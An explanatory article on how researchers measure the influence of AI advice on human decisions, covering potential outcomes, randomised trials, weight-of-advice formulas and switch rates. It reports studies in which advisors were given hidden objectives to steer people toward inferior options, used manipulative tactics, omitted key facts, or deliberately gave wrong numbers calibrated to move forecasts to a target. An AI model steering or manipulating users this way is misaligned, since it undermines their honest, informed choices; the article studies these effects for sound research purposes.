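# Measuring how far AI advice shifts human decisions

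## Influence and truthfulness are different properties of advice

An AI advisor is a system, usually a chatbot, that gives information, arguments or a recommendation to a person who then makes a decision. Its influence is the difference between what people decide with its advice and what they would have decided without it, or with different advice. Researchers measure that difference mostly by experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute alone reports running dozens of experiments over two years, with more than 80,000 participants (*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026).

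Suppose an employee has to choose between two pension plans. Plan A has low fees and good returns over the past ten years. Plan B costs more but guarantees a minimum payout. The employee asks a chatbot, which gives A's fees and returns correctly but doesn't mention B's guarantee. The employee picks A. With only the two brochures, the employee would have read about the guarantee and picked B.

The decision changed even though nothing the chatbot wrote was false. The conversation therefore passes any truthfulness check, meaning any test that scores an advisor's statements by whether they are true or whether they match what the model holds true. If the chatbot's operator had set it up to favour A, this would be steering, which is influence towards an option that someone set or trained the advisor to favour, whether or not any of the advisor's statements are false.

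Whether advice is true depends on what it asserts, while its influence depends on how a person's decision with the advice differs from the one they would have made without it. Advice can have both properties, only one, or neither.

| | The decision changes | The decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| All statements true | The advisor describes A's low fees and leaves out B's guarantee. An employee who would have taken B takes A. | The advisor describes both plans in full. An employee who had already settled on A takes A. |
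| Some statements false | The advisor invents a tax rebate for A. An employee who would have taken B takes A. | The advisor gets the year of A's founding wrong. The employee doesn't care about the year and takes A as planned. |

One experiment gives a fairly clean example of true statements changing decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then argued for that option as well as it honestly could. A fact-checker would have found little to object to in this advice, yet participants, who did not know about the coin, chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50%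 expected by chance.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave an advisor a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. Preferences moved toward the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. False statements probably contributed, since some of these options were products that do not exist. Others were real products with a subscription trap or an oversold benefit, so the figure does not isolate the effect of false claims.

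A donation experiment is the closest candidate for a case where true statements did not change decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI advisors shared facts about the charity more often than the human advisors did, and participants rated their advice as more convincing. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The analysis included no fact-check of the chats, so the accuracy of the advisors' statements is an assumption.

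Part of the explanation seems to be that the advice was close to what people already had in mind. When the AI named an amount, it averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisors. Yet when the same model was asked directly for its own donation decision, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 tries. Anyone who had tested only the model's own opinion would have expected it to push people strongly toward giving, which it did not do in the conversations.

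The closest evidence on the last combination, falsehood without effect, concerns manipulative tactics more than false statements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, gave a model a covert goal, either alone or with explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics such as false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its responses with the explicit instructions and 8.8% without them. The two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed participants' beliefs or got them to sign a petition. The explicit instructions did make a difference on some measures in the finance and health tasks, so the tactics are not irrelevant, but their frequency is a poor measure of how often a model changes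 people's decisions.

### The decision nobody observes

Influence is the difference between two decisions, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(1) is the decision a person makes with the advice, and Y(0) is the decision the same person would make without it. If plan A is scored as 1 and plan B as 0, the influence on one person is Y(1) − Y(0). This is 1 if the advice moves the person to A, −1 if it moves the person away from A, and 0 if it does neither. For the employee above, Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0, so the influence is 1. Jerzy Neyman proposed potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to studies without randomisation.

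An employee either reads the advice or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes ever happens. The marketing researcher Brett Gordon made the same point about advertising in a talk summarised in MSI's *Close Enough?* (2022), saying that "no person can see and not see an ad" at once. Studies of the weight of advice partly solve this by asking the same person for an estimate before and after the advice. They then measure the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. But people also change their minds when they simply think about a question a second time.

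Comparing people who used the advisor with people who didn't can't by itself show how far the advice shifted their decisions, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose 60% of the employees who consulted the chatbot chose A, against 40% of the rest. The chatbot may have caused the 20-point gap, or the employees who consulted it may be younger, and younger employees may prefer A whatever advice they get.

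Researchers can measure how large this error gets in advertising, because platforms have run many randomised trials against which to check non-experimental estimates. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to recover the results of 663 large Facebook experiments from non-experimental data, using state-of-the-art methods and a great deal of data to correct for who saw the ads. In the 2023 version of the paper, they report that for outcomes near the final purchase, the median ad raised the outcome by 6%, and the median error of the corrected estimates was 62 percentage points. For outcomes early on the path to a purchase, the median effect was 28% and the median error was 115 percentage points.

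A study of AI and productivity found a similar pattern, though it did not examine advice. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had adopted AI coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. The company then gave 400 non-users access at random. Six months later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Productive researchers probably adopt new tools early, but those who adopted the tools on their own may also have had longer to learn them, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

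### Random assignment and the average effect

Random assignment deals with selection by letting chance, rather than the participants, determine who gets the advice. The two groups then differ only by chance in age, savings, taste for risk and everything else, including things nobody measured. The group without the advice is the control arm, and its decisions stand in for what the advised group would have done without it. We never observe Y(0) for an advised employee, but the control arm gives a fair estimate of its average. The average effect is the mean outcome in the advised group minus the mean outcome in the control arm.

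If 40% of 1,000 employees choose plan A without the advisor, and 55% of another 1,000 choose it with the advisor, the advisor's average effect is 55 − 40 = 15 percentage points.

A different sample of 2,000 employees would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. The standard error of a difference between two shares, the typical size of its chance error, is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀. In this trial, it is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45/1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60/1,000, or about 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 11 to 19 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 employees in each group, the interval around the same 15-point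 difference would run from about 1 to 29 points. That range is compatible both with an advisor that has almost no effect and with one that changes the choices of more than a quarter of the staff.

The interval matters just as much when a trial finds no significant difference. Maier and colleagues' figures imply that AI advice lowered donations by about £4.60 compared with no advice, with a 95% interval from roughly £10 less to £1 more. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the chatbot's advice reduced donations by a third.

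An average effect is also a net figure. An effect of fifteen points may mean that the advisor moved 150 of every 1,000 employees to A and none away from it, or that it moved 300 to A and 150 away. Individuals can change their decisions even when the average effect is near zero. In the donation experiment, two people cut their planned gifts by £96 and £73 after talking to the AI, while one person raised theirs by £72 after talking to a human.

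Participants also have to stay in the arm they were assigned to. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how AI access changes human performance. One of them expected cheating to be a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials. A patient in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but an employee in the control arm of the pension trial can open a chatbot in another window. If that chatbot gives similar advice, the measured effect shrinks.

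Researchers may also be tempted to choose which outcomes to count after seeing the results. A pension trial could record the chosen plan, the monthly contribution, the employee's confidence and many other outcomes. If it records 20 outcomes and the advisor has no effect, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Preregistration is the standard protection. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan with their hypotheses, main outcomes and analysis, and anything they add afterwards counts as exploratory.

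Herdağdelen and colleagues keep to this distinction when they label one of their findings exploratory. The agent's positions, which were assigned by coin flip, alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations to roll out or discontinue the policy, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. This weakens the plan as a safeguard but does not undo the randomisation.

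### When influence is a good thing

Good advice should change decisions. Someone about to pick the wrong pension plan benefits from an influential advisor, and *The Ethics of Generative AI (2025)* points out that people, as social animals, rely on each other's influence all the time. A large average effect on decisions is therefore not evidence of harm.

The amount by which advice shifts decisions reveals little about whether the advice is good, as a study of doctors shows. In one part of *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions (2026)*, clinicians who saw AI-generated treatment plans chose one of them 38.5% of the time, while unaided clinicians arrived at the same plans 15.6% of the time. The share rose from 29.7% to 57.2% when the advice was good and from 1.8% to 17.8% when it was poor. These two shifts did not differ significantly in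 size, but only the shift toward good plans helped the patients in these cases. Distinguishing the two requires independent knowledge of which plans were good, and for a choice like the pension there may be no agreed answer.

Much of the argument about AI influence concerns the means more than the result. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion means offering relevant facts and sound reasons while being open about the goal. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Influence is broader than all of these because it can be unintended. For example, a chatbot that mentions option A first may move people toward A even if nobody meant it to.

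The definitions differ in how they apply to the pension chatbot. *Inter-Agent Influence (2026)*, which is about AI agents influencing one another, ties deception to false inputs, and on that view the chatbot did not deceive. It did deceive by Akbulut and colleagues' definition if the omission was deliberate and the employee took silence about a guarantee to mean there was none. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward a hidden objective, which would seem to include even an honest advocate that doesn't disclose its side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. They can measure influence without resolving this disagreement, because they need only decisions and a comparison. For the same reason, the measurement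 can't show whether the influence was legitimate.

### Without which advice?

"Without the advice" can mean several things. If we add more invented numbers to the pension example, 40% of people choose A with no advisor, 45% with a neutral advisor that covers both plans evenly, 55% with an advisor that favours A, and 30% with one that favours B. We could then correctly say that the A-favouring advisor's influence is 15 points compared with no advisor, 10 points compared with the neutral advisor, or 25 points compared with the B-favouring advisor.

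An employer who wonders what will happen if the company switches the chatbot on needs the 15 from the comparison with no advisor. Someone who suspects the chatbot of favouritism needs the 10 from the comparison with a neutral advisor, which separates the favouritism from the effect of having any advisor. The 25 from the comparison of opposed advisors shows how much the outcome depends on which side the advisor takes, and it is the largest because it adds the shifts in both directions. Sabour and colleagues compared their misaligned advisors with a neutral one, while Herdağdelen and colleagues compared opposed advisors. The donation experiment had a group with no advisor, but only the people who got advice had to state a preference beforehand, so that comparison also includes any effect of stating a preference.

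Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts who described control arms with basic internet search, non-AI software or human experts on hand. One expert said that an effect is "always relative to something". In the Google DeepMind study, the control arm read information cards that favoured one option. On one health measure, the model with a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned toward. Because the cards were one-sided, this result does not show that the model pushed anyone the other way.

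Smith and colleagues had 488 people talk to an advisor with a harmful hidden objective, and showed some of them on-screen warnings about its tactics. Beliefs shifted 78% less toward the advisor's objective among people who saw the warnings. Both groups talked to a manipulative advisor, so the 78% measures the effect of the warnings. Measuring the effect of the advisor itself would require a third group with no advisor.

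## Weight of advice: comparing estimates before and after

A short experiment can measure how far a person follows numerical advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advisor's estimate and then gives a final estimate. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and the design goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The judge is the person who decides, and the advisor can be another person, a group or a computer program.

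In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) ran a typical version with 30 students. In the first phase, a computer asked them for the dates of 15 events from the past 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They learned only afterwards that there was a second phase, in which the computer repeated each question and showed them their own earlier answer and an estimate from an advisor identified by a letter, such as "advisor K". For the Suez Canal, a student might see 1905 as their own answer and 1830 as the advisor's. The student then typed a final estimate. The computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 estimates that other participants had given in an earlier study. The students did not see the correct dates during the experiment. Each final estimate with a better than average score earned a small bonus, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

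The weight of advice is then

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give an example in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* with a first estimate of 150, advice of 163 and a final estimate of 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. Someone who sticks to 150 has a weight of 0, and someone who switches to 163 has a weight of 1. The name comes from writing the final estimate as a weighted average, 0.38 × 163 + 0.62 × 150, in which the advice has a weight of 0.38 and the person's first estimate has the rest.

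Dividing the shift by the distance between the first estimate and the advice lets researchers compare answers to different questions. A shift of 20 years is 80% of the way to advice that was 25 years away, but only 10% of the way to advice that was 200 years away. The formula requires numerical estimates, so it doesn't work for a choice between two pension plans.

### People usually move less than halfway

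Using the same ratio, Harvey and Fischer (1997) found in *Taking Advice* that participants moved about 20–30% of the way to the advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called the general tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion egocentric discounting. They also found that an advisor's reputation forms quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain.

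In Yaniv's experiment with historical dates, students gave advice an average weight of 0.27. At that weight, a student who had dated the Suez Canal to 1905 would move to 1885 after receiving the advice of 1830. The students and their advisors were about equally accurate, in which case a weight near 0.5 usually gives the best results, but 28 of the 30 students averaged less than that. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's. Consistent with this, students whose first estimates were more accurate, and who presumably had more reasons to draw on, gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others.

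Later research puts the average somewhat higher. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, note that a 2006 review gave 0.2 to 0.3 as the usual range, while a 2023 meta-analysis found an average of 0.39. The meta-analysis, by Bailey and colleagues (*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*), covers 129 datasets and 17,296 participants. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

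But people do not always discount advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian game show whose contestants estimate quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, with up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) at stake. Three times per show, a contestant can ask for another estimate from family and friends, celebrities or viewers in their home town, and may then change their answer. The average weight of advice over 147 such estimates was 0.58. The money may not have raised the weight, because contestants chose when to ask and probably did so when they felt least sure.

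### Where the ratio breaks down

The formula works well when the advice is some distance from the first estimate and the final estimate falls between the two. This table shows other cases with a first estimate of 150.

| Advice | Final estimate | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 155 | 5/13 | 0.38 |
| 163 | 145 | −5/13 | −0.38 |
| 163 | 170 | 20/13 | 1.54 |
| 151 | 155 | 5/1 | 5 |
| 149 | 155 | 5/−1 | −5 |
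| 150 | 155 | 5/0 | undefined |

The weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because there is no distance to cover. Researchers have to drop these cases, which leaves out some real influence. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*) found that advice raised people's confidence more the closer it was to their first estimate, even when they didn't change their answer. A chatbot that confirms a wrong guess may keep someone from checking it, but the weight of advice can't measure this effect.

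Tiny distances between the initial estimate and the advice are worse, because a single case can dominate the average. Suppose nine people have a weight of 0.3, and a tenth moves from 150 to 155 after receiving advice of 151, which gives a weight of 5. The average is then 0.77. If the tenth person had received advice of 149 and made the same final estimate, the average would have been −0.23.

Researchers usually truncate the ratios, counting everything above 1 as 1 and everything below 0 as 0. Some also leave out cases in which the advice was very close to the first estimate. Truncation changes the two averages above to 0.37 and 0.27, which seem much more sensible. Values outside the range are also uncommon. Løhre and Halkjelsvik estimate that they make up perhaps less than 5% of cases, and in Yaniv's first study more than 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice.

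But truncation can make advice appear to have influence when it has none. Suppose everybody ignores the advice of 163, but on second thought half raise their estimates by 4 and half lower them by 4. Their weights are 0.31 and −0.31, which correctly average 0. Truncation changes the negative weights to 0, and the average rises to 0.15. However, random second thoughts would produce about as many negative weights as positive ones, and negative weights are rare in practice, so random second thoughts can't explain much of the usual 0.3.

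Second thoughts are a bigger problem when they mostly go in one direction. Suppose people who get no advice move from 150 to 153 on average when they answer again, while people who see the advice of 163 move from 150 to 155. The formula still gives a weight of 0.38 for the advised group. But they would have moved 3 of those 5 units without advice, so the advice accounts for only 2 of the 13 units between 150 and 163, a weight of 0.15.

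Only a control group that also answers twice can show this directly. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports an experiment with such a group, in which 189 students each gave a first and a final estimate of the distances between European capitals. One randomly chosen group got no advice between the two estimates and just thought about each answer again.

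Yaniv's studies had no such group, but the third one partly avoids the problem. A computer generated the advice by adding or subtracting between 15 and 75 years from each respondent's first estimate, so that half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away from it. If people drift towards the truth when they reconsider, the drift raises the measured weight of advice pointing towards the true date and lowers the weight of advice pointing away, so it should roughly cancel out in the overall average. The average was still about 0.3, which suggests that most of the measured influence was real. It also means that people gave almost a third of the weight to made-up numbers. Even the better-informed respondents moved about 23% of the way towards advice that pointed in the wrong direction, compared with 31% for advice that pointed in the right one.

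The weight of advice can also understate an advisor's influence. In the experiments by Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, advice improved the students' first estimates on later questions, particularly when the advice was good. Those first estimates already contained some of the advisor's influence, but the formula treats them as the students' own opinion. The missed influence could be large for someone who has consulted the same chatbot every day for a year.

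Having to state a first estimate may also affect the result. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) compared people who formed an opinion before they saw other people's estimates with people who couldn't. Those without a prior opinion made better use of the estimates, although they were less confident in their answers. Unlike a student who has just typed 1905, most people who ask a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened have no earlier answer to hold on to, so weights measured in the laboratory probably understate how far they follow the chatbot's answer. Measuring pass-through, which compares groups that got different advice, doesn't require a first estimate.

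The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the person's first estimate, so it isn't a fixed property of a person or an advisor. In Yaniv's third study, the better-informed respondents gave a weight of 0.31 to advice about 18 years from their first estimate and 0.23 to advice about 72 years away. Yet they moved their estimates roughly 17 years in response to the more distant advice, compared with 5 or 6 for the nearer advice. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt used a finer range of distances and found low weights at both ends. People often kept their first estimate when the advice was very near, and they discounted advice that was very far away. The absolute shift still kept growing with distance. An advisor can therefore move people a long way by naming an extreme number, even if the weight falls. Researchers who looked only at the weight might conclude that the extreme advice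 had less influence.

### The same average from different people

Suppose ten employees each plan to save £100 a month for their pension, and a chatbot recommends £200. If all ten raise their savings to £130, the average weight of advice is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if seven stay at £100 and three go to £200. The difference matters if, for example, the pension plan requires at least £150 a month, because three employees can then join in the second case and none in the first.

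Real data look like a mixture of the two. When Yaniv sorted the 450 answers in the first study by weight, 58% were at 0.3 or below, 20% were around the middle and 22% were at 0.7 or above. Fairly few were close to the average of 0.27. Løhre and Halkjelsvik note that, across studies, the distribution often has peaks at 0 (people keep their own estimate), 0.5 (they average the two) and 1 (they take the advisor's).

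Himmelstein and Budescu's model treats advice-taking as two steps. The person first decides whether to decline the advice (weight 0), adopt it (weight 1) or compromise. Only people who compromise go on to the second step, in which they settle on a weight somewhere between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise

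If 10% adopt, 50% decline and 40% compromise with an average weight of 0.5, the overall average is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30. If nobody adopts, 20% decline and 80% compromise with an average weight of 0.375, the overall average is also 0.30. The statistical version estimates the two steps separately. A multinomial logistic regression predicts whether a person adopts, declines or compromises, and a beta regression, which suits quantities between 0 and 1, predicts the weight among those who compromise. This allows a factor, such as the advisor's competence or the distance of the advice, to affect one step without affecting the other.

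This helps to explain the low weights for advice close to the first estimate. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed data from a study by Schultze and colleagues and found that the low weights came from the first step. People mostly declined the nearby advice outright rather than moving a small share of the way towards it, perhaps because the difference didn't seem worth bothering about. A weight of exactly 0 can also have other causes. Someone who thinks in multiples of five may stay at 150 after advice of 153 even though they took the advice seriously.

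In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the two-step model to 49 studies with more than 100,000 observations. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people adopted the advice in full fairly rarely. An average of 0.3 is therefore less misleading than it would be if most people chose between their own estimate and the advice. But the studies and the participants differed a great deal, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. Readers can't tell from the average alone which kind of study it comes from, so researchers should also report the shares of people who declined, adopted and compromised.

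### When the advice comes from an algorithm

The best-known comparison of human and algorithmic advice predates today's chatbots. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. All then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that the number came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged 415 people's guesses.

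The average weight was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. For someone whose first guess was 150 pounds, the difference changes the final estimate by about 2 pounds. People's confidence also rose more after the algorithm's advice. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. In a later experiment, however, national security professionals who make forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

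Comparing the labels avoids some of the problems described above. Both groups gave a first estimate and saw the same number, so second thoughts should have moved them by similar amounts and can't easily explain the difference of 0.15. But that difference measures the influence of the word "algorithm", not of the advice itself.

In Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis, the difference came from the first step of their model, where more people adopted the algorithm's number outright. Among those who compromised, the label had no clear effect on how far they moved. A shift from 0.30 to 0.45 in this case means that some people stopped using their own estimate altogether, not that everyone trusted the algorithm a little more.

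These figures are also a poor guide to the influence of current AI advisors. The participants saw one number without any reasons, whereas a chatbot can explain its estimate, answer objections and ask what the person is worried about.

### Two averages from the same data

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows how much can depend on the way researchers combine the individual ratios. As part of a university course assignment, 69 participants played city managers in an online game. In each round, they forecast a quantity such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, saw advice and then gave a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from an "enterprise AI" that belonged to the city, a "personal AI" that stood for an outside assistant like ChatGPT, or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri had fixed all the numbers in advance, so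 no AI was involved. Each participant saw each source on its own in two rounds, which gives 138 rounds per source.

They calculated the weights in two ways.

| Source of the advice | Pooled weight | Average over participants |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

By the pooled weights, people followed the enterprise AI most. By the participant averages, they followed it least. Both columns describe the same forecasts.

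The participant average is the simpler of the two. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the ratio for every round, averaged it for each participant, then averaged those results across participants. They left out rounds in which the advice was within 5 units of the first forecast, and they truncated the ratios to between 0 and 1. These choices made little difference, and the average for the enterprise AI stayed at 0.38 or 0.39 under every combination of cut-off and truncation they tried.

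The pooled weight comes from a regression. It is the single number w for which "first forecast + w × distance to the advice" comes closest to the final forecasts across all rounds, where closeness means the smallest sum of squared errors. If d is the distance from the first forecast to the advice in a round, and s is how far the participant moved, the solution is

w = sum of (d × s) / sum of d²

Since s equals d times the ratio for that round, w is an average of the ratios weighted by d². A round with advice 200 units away counts 100 times as much as one with advice 20 units away.

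For example, suppose the advice in one round is 20 units from the participant's initial estimate and the participant moves 4 units toward it, a ratio of 0.2. In another round, the advice is 200 units away and the participant moves 140, a ratio of 0.7. The simple average of the two ratios is 0.45. The pooled weight is (20 × 4 + 200 × 140) / (20² + 200²) = 28,080 / 40,400, or about 0.70, so the first round has little effect on it.

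The pooled weights in the city manager game exceed the simple averages for all three sources, so participants must have moved a larger share of the way when the advice was far from their forecast. Yaniv's better-informed respondents did the opposite, probably because the distance arose differently. In Yaniv's third study, the computer set the distance, so far-off advice looked odd to people who knew something about the date. In the game, the advice for each task was fixed, and a large distance often meant that the participant's first forecast had been a wild guess, which gave them good reason to defer. Yaniv's second study gives some support to this explanation, since less-informed respondents gave far-off advice a weight of 0.49, slightly more than the 0.44 they gave to nearby advice.

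Neither ranking of the three sources is reliable. The 95% interval for the enterprise AI's pooled weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and adding five more participants moves the estimate from 0.65 to 0.70. None of the differences between the participant averages is statistically significant. The sources also appeared with different tasks, in the same order for everyone, so the tasks could explain any real difference.

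The simple average shows how a typical participant treats a typical piece of advice, including the many cases where the advice and the first forecast nearly agree, so little is at stake. The pooled weight mostly reflects the large disagreements, where an advisor can change a forecast the most. A company could report 0.65 to make its advisor look influential or 0.38 to make it look harmless. Researchers can guard against this by naming the formula in their preregistration or by publishing both figures.

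Unlike the simple ratio, the regression can also handle more than one advisor. In rounds where participants saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. A ratio based on the enterprise AI alone would have overstated its influence when both recommendations fell on the same side of the first forecast, because some of the movement was caused by the personal AI, and understated it when they fell on opposite sides.

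These weights apply only to advice that people have seen. In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They saw it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 20% when it had ten characters and the time limit was shorter. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it in these rounds. An advisor with a high weight may still have little influence overall if few people consult it.

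### Using the weight to steer

An advisor that knows the weight a person gives its advice can correct for it. If the advisor recommends 160, the person who starts at 150 and gives advice a weight of 0.38 will move only to about 154. To move the person to 160, the advisor has to recommend about 176, because 0.38 × 26 is roughly 10. Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model includes this correction and another for the competing advice of a personal AI. If the personal AI's estimate is above the advisor's target, the advisor should aim lower to compensate, and lower still the more likely people are to consult the personal AI. The target in the model may be the truth or whatever the institution behind the advisor wants.

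In a simple version tested in the game, the enterprise AI's advice was wrong by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. If the correct answer was 500 and the personal AI said 540, the enterprise AI would say 460, and participants didn't know about the adjustment. A truthfulness check would mark 460 as wrong, although it was meant to bring the final forecast closer to the truth. The average error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 units less error to 4.5 units more, so the improvement may be due to chance. Even perfectly balanced recommendations could not have eliminated the error, because participants still gave some weight to their own first forecasts.

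## Choices between options, and how much influence is right

When people choose between options, researchers count how often they end up with the advisor's option, since an employee who has picked pension plan B can't move 40% of the way to plan A. The result depends heavily on which cases the researchers include.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final choices that match the advice. The switch rate is the share of people who change to the advisor's option among those who first chose something else. To calculate it, researchers have to ask for a choice both before and after the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed did so.

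Here are three invented groups of 100 employees with the same agreement rate.

| | First choice matched the advice | First choice differed | Switched to the advice | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the advice | 79 | 21 | 0 | 79% | 0% |
| Some follow it | 70 | 30 | 9 | 79% | 30% |
| Most follow it | 40 | 60 | 39 | 79% | 65% |

The agreement rate is 79% even where the advice changed nobody's choice, because 79 employees had already picked the advisor's plan. The switch rate separates the three groups. Multiplying it by the share of initial disagreements gives the share of all decisions that changed, which is 30% × 30% = 9% in the middle row. An advisor that rarely disagrees with people can therefore have a high switch rate and still change very few decisions.

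The two measures differ widely in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people each made 50 predictions from short profiles. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see a partner again. Participants answered, saw the predictions of one, three or five AIs with a short explanation, and answered again. With one AI, agreement rates were 80% to 86%, but switch rates were only 33% to 54%. These figures imply that people's first answers already matched the AI's in about 70% of cases.

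The agreement rate can also rise when influence doesn't. In the reoffending task, agreement went from 80% with one AI to 85% with five, but no other measure of reliance rose significantly. The majority view of five AIs may have matched people's own first answers more often.

The switch rate can overstate the influence of advice when there are only two options, because anyone who changes their mind after a disagreement switches to the advisor's option, even if the advice played no part. As with estimates, a control group that chooses twice without advice would show how often this happens. Researchers can also skip the first choice and compare how often people with and without the advice choose the option it recommends. In the study of sepsis treatment, the advice raised agreement with the AI's plans from 15.6% to 38.5%. This 22.9-point increase is 27% of the 84.4% of decisions that would otherwise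 have differed from the advice. The 27% is equivalent to a switch rate if the advice caused nobody to reject a plan they would otherwise have chosen.

### Shifts that don't change the choice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude cases where the person's first answer already matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether a person who then keeps that answer relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason. The exclusion is sensible, but these measures, like the weight of advice, miss the effect on people who were wavering until the advisor confirmed their choice.

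Changes in confidence can capture some of this. In the income task, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated their confidence from 0 to 6. When all three AIs on a panel agreed with one another, average confidence rose from 3.90 before the advice to 4.41 after it. When one AI dissented, average confidence fell from 3.47 to 3.26.

Researchers can also combine the choice and the confidence in one number. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), people answered two-option questions, such as which of two cities a photo showed, on a slider from "definitely" one to "definitely" the other. Researchers can use such a slider to calculate a weight of advice for a choice. Suppose the slider runs from 0 (certainly plan A) to 100 (certainly plan B), and an employee at 10 sees advice at 80 and moves to 40. The employee has moved 30 of the 70 points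 toward the advice, a weight of 0.43, but still prefers A and so would not count as a switch.

Vodrahalli and colleagues let the weight go as high as 5 instead of capping it at 1, because people who combine advice with their own knowledge can become more certain than the advisor. They found the same two steps as in the research on numerical estimates. Labelling identical advice as coming from an AI or from people affected how often participants moved the slider, but made little difference to how far they moved it when they did.

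### The best weight for an estimate

None of these measures shows whether people follow advice too much or too little. For numerical estimates, this question has a simple answer under certain assumptions.

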